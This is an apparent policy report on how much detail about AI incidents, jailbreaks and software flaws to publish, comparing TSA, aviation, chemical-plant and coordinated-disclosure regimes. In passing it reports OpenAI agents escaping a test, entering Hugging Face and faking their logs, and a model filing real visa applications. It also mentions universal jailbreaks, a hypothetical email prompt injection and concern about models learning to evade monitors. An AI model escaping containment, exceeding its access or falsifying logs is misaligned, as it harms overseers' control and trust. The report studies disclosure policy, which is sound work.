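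The committee found that the TSA had made significant improvements. In 2012 the agency replaced separate policies with a single handbook, which included a template for removing the label. It introduced training for each office and an online system for reporting improper disclosures. But the committee warned that political appointees could still easily bypass the SSI Office. It recommended that the TSA's head always explain in writing, before a release, why he or she was overruling the office.

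At the end of 2016, however, the department's inspector general accused the TSA of "abusing its stewardship of the SSI program" and concluded that nobody could trust the agency to run it, according to POGO's *TSA Found to be Abusing Pseudo-Classification System (Again)*. He was objecting to the agency's treatment of his own office's work, so he was not neutral. Nobody seems to have counted how many documents the TSA labelled wrongly before and after the reforms. The handbook and training may have reduced honest mistakes, but officials who wanted to hide something could still use the label.

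Secrecy can also weaken the pressure to fix a problem. In 2026, nearly five months after the inspector general issued an audit of TSA passenger screening, the agency still had not sent its required response, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Classification, not the SSI label, kept that audit secret, but passengers were just as unable to ask what the agency was doing about its findings.

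### How aviation handles accidents

The aviation industry is far more open about crashes that have nothing to do with an attack. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents and publishes its findings, including mistakes by named airlines and manufacturers. It keeps cockpit voice recordings private but can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Courts cannot admit the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although the parties can use its factual findings.

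Most mistakes don't cause a crash, and the people who make them may be the only ones who know. NASA has run a confidential system for reporting such mistakes since 1976. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, can send NASA a report. NASA's analysts may call the pilot to ask questions. They then remove identifying details and publish many of the reports in a searchable database. If they learn of an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can deal with it.

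The pilot gets some legal protection in return. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it will not impose a penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has not broken the rules in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA suits the role because it doesn't license pilots or employ the airline crews who report to it.

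The European Union goes further by making many reports compulsory. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others must report certain safety events within 72 hours, usually to their employer. The employer normally has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. The authorities keep individuals' names out of their databases. Employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes, but they can act against wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. The public mainly sees yearly reviews of combined, anonymous data, so the European system is less open than NASA's.

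These systems work partly because they tell readers how a mistake happened without revealing who made it. SSI rules tend to do the reverse. After 12 months, the TSA may name an airport that broke the rules, but it still withholds details that would show others how to break them.

### When someone wants the accident to happen again

Several proposals for AI incident reporting, including the safe harbour suggested by GovAI, borrow from aviation. Investigators can publish exactly how ice brought down an aeroplane, so that pilots and manufacturers can learn from it, without making ice any more dangerous. But an attacker who reads an equally detailed account of how someone got past a guardrail can try the same method on another model.

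Aviation treats attacks differently from accidents. The FBI, not the National Transportation Safety Board, led the investigation of the September 11 hijackings, and the TSA shares many lessons from attacks only with people who need to know them.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents. Safety reporting covers harm that a system does to others, while security reporting covers attacks on the system and requires more information about the attacker. The paper's expert contributors also worried about leaks and about attacks on the reporting system itself. A database of unfixed weaknesses in AI agents would be worth stealing, unlike NASA's database of altitude mistakes, most of which is already public.

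The decision to publish a detail of an AI incident should depend more on whether an attacker could reuse it than on what caused the incident. Many incidents have no attacker and could be reported publicly with little risk. But no outsider told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, and the agents still found software flaws that a criminal could have used. The last two incidents in the table are hypothetical.

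| Incident | Could an attacker reuse the details? | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's model submitted real visa applications after a practice form failed** | Hardly | A full account |
| **OpenAI's agents escaped a test and entered Hugging Face** | The software flaws, until someone fixed them | The causes and timeline at once, the flaws after the fix |
| **A hidden instruction in an email makes an agent open a water valve** | Yes, while similar agents remain vulnerable | A general warning at once, the wording later |
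| **A user gets instructions for growing a pathogen from a chatbot** | Yes, possibly for years | How the guardrail failed in general terms, without the instructions |

AI incidents may also involve an adversary that aviation doesn't have, the AI system itself. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers train new models on large amounts of text from the internet, so a published explanation of exactly how a company caught its agents could end up in the training data of later models. It is not clear how much this would help a model avoid detection, but it is a reason to describe monitoring systems in less detail than the rest of an incident.

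Removing names would also do less to keep reports anonymous in AI, because there are only a few frontier developers, compared with several hundred thousand American pilots. NASA's approach might work better for individual engineers, who are much more numerous and sometimes notice problems that their managers would rather not report. They would need to report to a body that neither regulates nor employs them, and that body would have to remove their names and any technical detail an attacker could reuse.

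## Chemical plant accident scenarios: public access in reading rooms

Nearly two decades before Bayer tried to avoid a public debate about its West Virginia plant, Congress decided that people living near such plants should know how an accident could harm them. Unlike the PCII and SSI rules, which keep sensitive documents from the general public, the rules for chemical plants let anyone read a company's worst-case accident scenario. Readers may see it only on paper in a supervised room and may not take a copy home.

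### Why plants had to describe their worst accident

After the Bhopal disaster, Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to make plants with large amounts of toxic or flammable chemicals file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plans had to be available to the public. About 15,000 plants had filed one by April 2000, according to *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), a proposed rule from EPA and the Department of Justice.

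A plan covers the plant's accident history, safety measures and emergency arrangements. It also contains an "off-site consequence analysis", which describes hypothetical accidents. For the worst case, the company assumes that the largest amount of a chemical in any single tank or pipe escapes, usually in light wind. It then estimates how far the danger would reach, how many people live within that distance, and whether any schools or hospitals are.

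EPA considered putting the plans on the internet, as many members of its advisory committee recommended. The FBI and intelligence agencies objected that people anywhere in the world could then search for American plants to attack, and the searches would leave no record. EPA agreed to keep the scenarios offline, but officials worried that FOIA would still force the agency to release them electronically to anyone who asked.

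In August 1999, Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). It exempted the accident scenarios from FOIA and restricted access to them for at least a year, while the government assessed how much publishing them online would increase the risk of attack and how much disclosure would reduce accidents. The president then had to write rules that minimised the risk of both attacks and accidents.

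### The two assessments

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) called the risk of attack "real and credible". In the previous two years, police had twice caught domestic terrorist groups plotting to cause chemical releases at American facilities. The assessment warned that an online collection of scenarios would offer attackers "one-stop shopping" for targets. Some of the same facts were available elsewhere, but turning them into a list of targets took technical skill.

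The department also ranked the details by how much they would help an attacker, and the proposed rule largely followed its ranking.

| Detail in the scenario | Use to an attacker | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| **How far the release would reach, and who lives or goes to school there** | Comparing plants to find the deadliest target | Reading rooms |
| **The chemical, the quantity and how the release starts** | A rough idea of how to cause one | Reading rooms |
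| **Safety equipment that would limit the release** | Limited, and much of it was already public | Internet |

EPA concluded that disclosure would probably significantly reduce serious accidents at the plants covered by the programme. Those plants had reported about 1,900 such accidents in five years, which killed 33 people and injured 8,300. EPA's main evidence came from a different programme, a public inventory of companies' toxic emissions. Reported emissions had fallen by 43% since 1988 while industrial production rose by 28%, though EPA acknowledged that other factors had contributed to the fall. The comparison is also imperfect because neighbours can follow a plant's emissions from year to year, whereas a serious accident may never happen.

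EPA also found that people seldom ask for information on paper, which suggested that few would use reading rooms. Local emergency planning committees, which prepare communities for chemical accidents, held data on about 560,000 facilities and received only about 3,500 requests a year. The public was at least 250 times more likely to look at the data on one environmental group's website.

### What visitors may do

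The final rules came out in August 2000, and the government set up 55 reading rooms in federal buildings. Visitors may read the scenarios and take notes, but they may not photocopy or remove them. The Department of Justice had warned that anyone who took a paper copy home could scan it and post it online.

EPA lets visitors who show photo identification and sign in read the scenarios for up to ten plants anywhere in the country each month. People who prove where they live or work may also read the scenarios for every plant that could affect their local planning committee's area. Staff keep the sign-in sheets for three years, and investigators can use them.

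The programme now covers nearly 12,000 plants, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*. A visitor limited to ten scenarios a month would need about a century to read them all. The limit makes it hard to search the country for the deadliest target but still lets residents learn about the plants near them.

The 1999 act restricts the form of the information more than its substance. Officials may describe a scenario to the public in their own words, but they may not hand out the original pages or publish a state or national ranking of plants. An official who deliberately breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million for a year's violations. A company may publish its own scenarios. Each plan's executive summary is also public and briefly describes the possible consequences. People can enter an address in an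 EPA system to find out whether an accident might reach it.

The penalties deterred officials from saying things the act allowed. EPA found in 2000 that many state and local officials refused to obtain or discuss the scenarios because they feared disclosing something by accident, although the act punished only deliberate disclosures.

The rest of each plan was supposed to stay public, and in 2000 EPA had it online. EPA later restricted access to the whole database, even though the act covered only the scenarios. People then had to file a FOIA request, ask a state or local official, or visit a reading room to see a plant's accident history.

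### Few people visit

EPA's 2022 *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection* reports 227 reading room visits from 2013 to 2015, 76 from 2016 to 2018, and about 30 from 2019 to 2021, when the pandemic closed some rooms. Visits barely recovered afterward. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* counts 36 from 2022 to 2024, or an average of one a month for the whole country. EPA's regional office for Texas and Louisiana, where much of the petrochemical industry is, reported no visits in those three years. State and local agencies may open their own reading rooms, but none of those EPA contacted had recorded any visitors.

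These figures are incomplete. For the 2022 count, EPA got responses from its headquarters and seven of its ten regions, and the regions had no figures for the rooms that the Department of Justice runs. EPA also did not report how many visitors were residents, journalists or company employees, or how they used the information.

EPA attributes the decline partly to an independent website that publishes data from the plans. But FOIA requesters don't receive the scenarios, so a website that relies on FOIA would not have them and can't fully explain the decline. Distance probably matters more. In its proposal *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (February 2026), EPA conceded that even large states have few reading rooms, and that these are generally not close to the communities at risk. Most rooms also require an appointment. At EPA's headquarters, visitors usually read for two or three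 hours while an employee watches, and the employee then spends half an hour shredding the paper.

A resident who visits a reading room can learn which chemical the plant holds and whether an accident could reach their child's school. That is enough to ask the company hard questions or plan an escape. A journalist can compare up to ten plants a month but can't publish a copy of the document to prove what it contains. Emergency planners have much better access because they can request electronic copies of the data for official use. The EPA expected to send out 330 discs of the data from 2019 to 2021.

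### Has disclosure prevented accidents or helped attackers?

There is little evidence on whether publishing plant information helps attackers. In its 2026 proposal, EPA cited a 2021 study that had found records of 84 deliberate incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries, but none of a terrorist attack on a North American processing plant since the 1970s. EPA also knew of no new data linking the publication of plant information to crime. This is somewhat reassuring about accident histories and lists of chemicals, which have been public in some form for much of the period since the 1970s. It is much less reassuring about the scenarios, because the government has always kept their most sensitive parts offline.

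The studies EPA cites on benefits are mostly about preparedness. Research reviews from 2020 and 2025 found that people who learn about a possible disaster beforehand know more about what to do and are more willing to do it. EPA cites no study that measured whether access to the scenarios reduced accidents. With about a dozen visits a year, the reading rooms could hardly have had a measurable effect.

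### The dispute over the rest of the plans

Since 2017, the main dispute has been about the less sensitive information. EPA ruled that year that plants must give basic safety information to anyone who asked. It reversed this in 2019, arguing that someone could combine facts that were already public to find a plant's weaknesses.

In 2024 EPA restored the duty, but only to people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. It chose that distance because 90% of worst-case toxic releases would reach no farther. These people could request information about a plant's chemicals, its accident history and some safety recommendations the company had rejected, but not the scenarios. In March 2024 EPA also launched a public data tool with an online map of the plants.

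The American Chemistry Council and other trade groups asked the Trump administration to remove the tool, citing security. EPA took it offline on April 18, 2025, according to a news report reproduced in Coming Clean's *The Government’s Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025). EPA administrator Lee Zeldin said the 2024 rule made plants "more vulnerable to attack" when he announced a review of it. Companies also complained about the cost and said other laws already required much of the same disclosure.

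Community groups replied that restoring the tool "will save lives" (Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters, *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool*, 2025). Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Moves to Redo Chemical Disasters Safety Protections* argues that federal law gives people a right to know which chemicals companies handle near them.

Removing the tool did little to stop a determined attacker, because the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a research group, had copied the plans in late 2024 and put them online as *Risk Management Plans*. The coalition now publishes a map that shows how close the plants are to schools and hospitals, according to Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. This information is close to what the Department of Justice had considered most useful for choosing a target. The removal mainly hurt residents who looked on EPA's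 website and didn't know about the copies.

In February 2026 EPA proposed a compromise that would bring the tool back and guarantee it in the regulations, but without the map. People could search only by county or plant name. Companies would no longer have to answer their neighbours' requests, which would save them about $13 million a year. EPA also asked for comments on removing the tool permanently, but warned that this might violate FOIA, which requires agencies to post records that people repeatedly request.

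EPA's own evidence gives it little reason to drop the map. EPA says in its proposal that the toxic emissions inventory has made similar information easily accessible without increasing security risks. Without the map, an attacker could still search county by county, but a family near a county line might never think to check the neighboring county.

The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI, 2026) opposed the proposal and objected that EPA had undermined the consultation on access to information by removing information. The comment period ended on May 11. EPA says on its website that the tool is still offline and that it will post news of the final rule there.

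### Could AI companies use reading rooms?

Reading without copying would suit descriptions of AI guardrails fairly well. A full account of a company's classifiers, account monitoring and known gaps could run to many pages. A researcher could spend a day reading it, judge whether the company's published summary was fair, and publish that judgement without being able to reproduce the whole document. Illinois already lets companies impose similar conditions on their auditors. The company should leave the exact scores that trigger blocking out of the reading copy, because a visitor could easily memorize them.

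Some of the chemical rules would need to change for AI. A limit of ten plants a month works because there are thousands of plants, but there are so few frontier developers that a visitor could read about all of them in a month. An AI reading room would therefore need stricter admission rules, perhaps admitting only researchers and journalists who had passed a background check. It would also need to offer more than the published summary, or specialists would have no reason to travel to it.

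Reading rooms are poorly suited to jailbreak prompts. The chemical rules mainly stop people from collecting and comparing thousands of scenarios, and notes on one plant are much less useful to someone looking for the deadliest target. But a single working jailbreak may be all an attacker needs. Banning notes would help protect the long strings of apparent nonsense that some jailbreaks use, but a visitor could memorise a short prompt in plain English and try it at home. The company should keep such prompts out of the room until it has blocked them.

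## Software flaws and jailbreaks: publication after a delay

The software industry mostly limits when people can read a dangerous document, rather than where, as chemical plant reading rooms do. Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker in private, then publishes the details after a fix or a deadline. Under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the secrecy has an end date from the start, unlike the secrecy of California's sealed incident reports, which has none.

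### A Windows flaw, from report to publication

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It reported a flaw in Windows to Microsoft in July 2026. The report and fix dates come from the team's public table, *Reporting Transparency*. The other dates follow from the team's rules, which Google Project Zero (2019) sets out and updates.

1. **July 23:** Project Zero sent Microsoft a technical description, which started a 90-day clock that would have run out on October 21.
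2. **About a week later:** The team was due to announce that it had reported a flaw in Windows, with the deadline but no technical details.
3. **August 11:** Microsoft released a fix, 19 days after the report.
4. **September 10:** The details were due to become public, 30 days after the fix, so that users had time to install it.

If Microsoft had missed the October deadline, Project Zero would normally have published anyway, though it allows up to 14 extra days if the maker commits to releasing a fix in that time. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, and the team publishes without waiting if the maker refuses to fix it.

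Before Google set up Project Zero, its researchers let software makers choose when to publish flaws. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Of the 1,927 flaws Project Zero counted from February 2015 to July 2025, makers fixed 96.9% within its 90-day deadline or the 14-day extension. These are the team's own figures, and makers might have become faster without the deadline, but the change is large. NIST had no such deadline for its 2024 red-team study, which it never published.

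Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw makes little difference to attackers, because a typical report describes only one part of a working attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find other flaws to use. The argument depends on unfixed flaws being rare and attacks being hard to build.

The team also applies the deadline to its own employer, Google. On November 3, 2026, five of the six entries on its list of overdue flaws were for Android and Pixel products.

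### Announcing a flaw before describing it

Project Zero began the early announcements as a trial in July 2025. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, explained that a chip company may fix its driver long before phone makers pass the fix on to their customers. If phone makers know a fix is coming, they can ask for it. Each early announcement, which Willis called "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", gives the product, its maker, the date of the report and the deadline.

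In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), security expert Bruce Schneier expressed mixed feelings about the change. One drawback is that users may worry about a flaw they can do nothing about. Willis accepted that some makers would get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they could fix.

California could do something similar with incident reports. It could announce within a week that a named developer had reported an incident, and keep the description sealed until the developer had fixed the weakness. Outsiders would then at least know there was an incident to ask about.

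### Telling governments and investors

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting, even if no fix exists yet. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies must also tell affected users.

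In October 2023, while legislators were negotiating the Act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that it would give government agencies a live database of unpatched flaws, which hackers would want to steal and the agencies might use for spying. The experts preferred that makers report flaws after a fix was available. The argument for reporting before a fix is that at least one attacker already knows about any flaw the rule covers, and officials can't protect hospitals or power companies from an attack they haven't heard of.

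The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but lets the national team that receives a report delay sending it to other countries' teams. The team may do this only on cybersecurity grounds and for no longer than strictly necessary. It must give ENISA its reasons and say when it expects to share the report. In the most sensitive cases, ENISA at first receives only basic facts, such as the product and the general nature of the attack. Limiting who receives the full report reduces the number of copies that could be stolen, though the first team still has one.

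From December 2027 the Act will also require makers to publish information about flaws they have fixed. They may wait until users have had a chance to install the fix, if they can justify the delay.

The US securities rule on breaches, in force since December 2023, is meant to inform investors. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The notice must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The company may leave out technical information about its systems, their weaknesses and its planned response if that detail would impede the response. It can delay the whole notice, initially for up to 30 days, only if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

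Unlike California's law, this rule separates the fact of an incident from the details an attacker could use. One weakness it shares with the AI laws is that the company decides whether the incident is serious enough to count.

| | Who learns first | Deadline | What may stay secret | When the secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Project Zero** | The maker | 90 days to fix the flaw | Technical details | 30 days after the fix, or at the deadline |
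| **Cyber Resilience Act** | National security team and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours | The report | No fixed date, but makers must describe fixed flaws from December 2027 |
| **US securities rule** | Investors and the public | Four business days | Details that would impede the response | No duty to publish them later |
| **California's SB 53** | Office of Emergency Services | Usually 15 days | The whole report | Never |

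### Why jailbreaks don't fit the timetable

Coordinated disclosure works best when one maker can release one fix that removes the flaw. Jailbreaks often do not meet this condition. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for them, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

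A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a reported prompt without waiting for users to install anything, an advantage over ordinary software. But it can't be sure that a reworded version will also fail. If the finder publishes the prompt 30 days later, attackers get a starting point for variations. People can also keep using a vulnerable copy of an open-weight model indefinitely.

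A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. Research by one of the essay's two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful requests, in two of the four frontier models it tested. If the finder tells only one company and publishes after that company's fix, attackers can still use the jailbreak on the other companies' models.

Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed flaws is also weak for jailbreaks. Turning one of its reports into an attack takes expert work, but an attacker may only need to copy a jailbreak written in ordinary language.

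### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Many AI companies have no process for receiving these reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Where policies discussed particular AI problems, they accepted reports of model extraction, in which someone copies a model by querying it, 90% of the time and reports of jailbreaks 27% of the time.

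The largest developers had improved only a little by August 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that its model would explain how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google's product lets users give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they can't describe the method or find out whether anyone acted on the report.

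Software researchers have shared institutions for handling flaws. Public catalogues give each known flaw a number, and since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports to all the affected makers. AI has no established equivalent for jailbreaks. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's process, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

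### Bounty programmes that never allow publication

OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers who find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but require them to sign a confidentiality agreement first. Anthropic's terms forbid researchers to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It is unclear whether researchers may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

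The companies have a good reason to keep jailbreak prompts secret while they still work, and some may help attackers find new ones even after a fix. But that doesn't justify permanent secrecy about how many jailbreaks researchers found or how long the fixes took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Both do this kind of testing and would benefit from better terms, but the contract language they quote supports their complaint.

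Anthropic already offers more open terms for some cyber jailbreaks. It started a programme for its Fable 5 model after the US government shut down access to the model over an alleged jailbreak. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. The programme doesn't pay for findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why it is more open than the weapons programme. The greater danger of weapons information could also explain some of the difference, but it could hardly explain the weapons programme's ban on discussing resolved cases.

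Developers also grade the severity of the jailbreaks that outsiders report, often by unpublished criteria, and a low grade protects the developer's reputation. A developer that fears lawsuits may prefer not to acknowledge a report at all, since acknowledging it would be evidence that the developer knew about the weakness.

The essay therefore proposes an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports by a common standard, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give them a limited period to respond. The clearinghouse would then help the finder publish, and it would release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how quickly each company fixes them. Attackers would gain little from these statistics, but the unpublished reports would be very useful to them, so the clearinghouse would face the same danger of theft that the experts saw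 in the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Publishing scores without the prompts

The MLCommons benchmark raises a different problem because it compares models instead of reporting one flaw to one maker. Maple and colleagues publish an overall grade for each of the eight models they tested. They pool the published results for each type of harm and each category of attack across all the models, so readers can't look up which model is weakest against a particular kind of attack.

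MLCommons keeps the prompts, the models' answers and the scoring records, and lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine them under controlled conditions. By October 2026, a member organisation had reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks, which is a useful check, although a member is less independent than an outside auditor.

Unlike Project Zero, which sets deadlines for publishing software flaws, the benchmark has no date for releasing its prompts. All eight models are open-weight, so no central fix could reach every copy and begin a countdown to publication. Publishing the prompts would also spoil the test.

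### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows how far repairs have fallen behind.

| Stage | Total on November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Possible flaws found by Claude models** | 37,966 |
| **Reviewed by outside security firms** | 6,376 |
| **Confirmed as real by those firms** | 6,009 |
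| **Reported to maintainers** | 5,087 |
| **Patched, as far as Anthropic knows** | 629 |

By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, of which maintainers had patched 97. The number reported but not known to be patched roughly tripled in about five months, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these are probably not real flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without having the outside firms check them.

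VulnCheck, a security company, is more critical. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. It also reported that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September while recording 15 more fixes. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen checked this criticism against Anthropic's figures and concluded that it is only partly justified. For example, the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find with Anthropic's model and patch in their own products. But by either count, most of the open-source flaws Anthropic has reported remain unpatched.

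Attackers have also become faster. A patch shows them where the flaw was, which helps them attack people who haven't installed it. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023. Most of that drop came before AI models could find flaws on today's scale, so AI is not the main explanation. But a model that can find a flaw in a large program should find it more easily when a patch points to the right lines.

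In November 2026 Anthropic responded by shortening its disclosure deadlines from the industry's usual 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) attributes the change to AI making it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Each extra month of secrecy therefore protects users less.

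The new deadlines apply to flaws reported on or after January 1, 2027. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report on the change, adds that Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, down from 45. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for some flaws that take longer to repair, such as those in critical infrastructure. Maintainers get 30 more days for serious flaws already past the old deadline, and Anthropic will then start publishing the ones they haven't fixed.

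The faster timetable is risky because maintainers are already overwhelmed. Project Zero could call publishing unfixed flaws harmless partly because it had published only 60 in a decade. Anthropic may soon have to publish many more, while AI is making attacks easier to build. A short deadline can make a slow company act, but it doesn't help a volunteer who has no time to write a fix. Anthropic could reduce the danger by supplying tested patches with its reports.

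### Proving later what a secret report said

Anthropic's ledger also shows how a finder can keep a report secret and later prove that it hasn't changed, using a method called a cryptographic commitment. The finder runs the report through a public formula that turns it into a short string called a hash. Changing even a comma in the report would produce a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the report from the hash. The finder publishes the hash immediately and the report later. Anyone can then run the formula on the report and check that the result matches the published hash.

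Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each fingerprint covers a flaw's location, description, reproduction steps, severity ratings and other details. The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2. Each entry reveals more at each stage.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| **Before the maintainer hears about the flaw** | The fingerprint and a date |
| **After Anthropic sends the report** | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
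| **After the disclosure deadline** | Also the project, the type of flaw and the original document, so that anyone can check the fingerprint |

Anthropic never removes a fingerprint. If it withdraws a finding, the entry stays in the ledger with a label, which makes it harder to quietly delete an embarrassing mistake. But a fingerprint can't show that a report is true, or that the company has entered everything it found. The date next to each fingerprint comes from Anthropic's records and may be earlier than the date the fingerprint was published, which is the only one outsiders can verify.

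California requires AI developers that redact their safety frameworks to keep the unredacted text for five years, but nobody could easily tell if a company changed it in the meantime. The company could publish a commitment, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the full text, along with the redacted version. An investigator could then check years later whether the text the company kept was the original.

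The company would have to add a secret random number to the document before computing the fingerprint, so that an attacker can't work out a short redaction by guessing. Suppose the company redacts only the score at which a classifier blocks a request, and the score is a number between 0 and 1 with three decimal places. Without the random number, an attacker who has the rest of the document could compute the fingerprint for each of the 1,001 possible scores and see which one matches. If the random number is 128 bits long, the attacker has to try about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities for each score, which is far too many to try. The company gives the investigator the random number together with the text.

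### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

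The statement urged people to move to the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. They also said they were strengthening the guardrails that stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail, one on a proposed digital signature method and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on now, and replacing it worldwide will take far longer than an ordinary software update. In Swire's terms, details of the method would help attackers a lot, while defenders don't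 need them to switch to the new standards.

Even the name of an algorithm might help an attacker in this case. Project Zero can safely say that it has found a flaw in Windows because everyone assumes that Windows has flaws. But a mathematician who learns that a particular cipher has a weakness knows that it is worth searching for, and AI has made such searches easier.

The lack of detail also did harm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with speculation that common encryption was already broken and that banks would soon be exposed. Bitcoin's price plunged, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. Secrecy was only partly to blame. On November 30 Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on the new standards, and on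 December 2 the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies in calling for the move to those standards to be sped up immediately. Many people confused the published attack with the privately disclosed findings. The companies' reassurance came three days after the NSA's warning. Releasing the two together would probably have prevented some of the panic without helping an attacker.

Outsiders still have to trust the companies and the government when they say the threat is not immediate. Both companies have an interest in how the public sees the discovery, since they also used the statement to argue against slowing this kind of research. The statement gives no date for releasing the details, so the secrecy could last long after the internet has moved to new standards.

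The statement does not mention a cryptographic commitment, although Anthropic already publishes them for ordinary software flaws. A commitment would let each company later prove what it knew when it told the public not to worry. Publishing one on December 5 would have revealed only that the findings existed by that day, which the companies were announcing anyway.

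## Anthropic's risk reports: an outside reviewer checks the redactions

A cryptographic commitment can prove that a company hasn't changed a secret document, but someone has to read the document to judge whether it needed to be secret. Since 2025 Anthropic has let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, check the redactions in some of its risk reports, in which the company assesses how its models could contribute to a catastrophe. METR reads the full text and publishes its opinion of what Anthropic removed. California's SB 53 requires companies to justify their redactions but not to have an outside reviewer check them.

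### METR's four criteria

The arrangement began with an October 2025 pilot report on the risk that a model would sabotage its developer's work. Anthropic said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, as well as commercially sensitive text if the harm from revealing it was "not justified by any commensurate public benefit". California's law doesn't require companies to weigh their trade secrets against the public interest.

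Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions on four criteria, which appear in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025):

1. **Scope:** What kind of information is missing, and how much?
2. **Justification:** Does the reviewer agree with the company's public reasons for removing it?
3. **Balance:** Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
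4. **Materiality:** Does the missing text matter to any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers had some assurance that nothing else was missing. METR accepted both of Anthropic's reasons for the redactions. It also found the balance reasonable, because publishing the passages would have done little for transparency or safety, or even made things worse.

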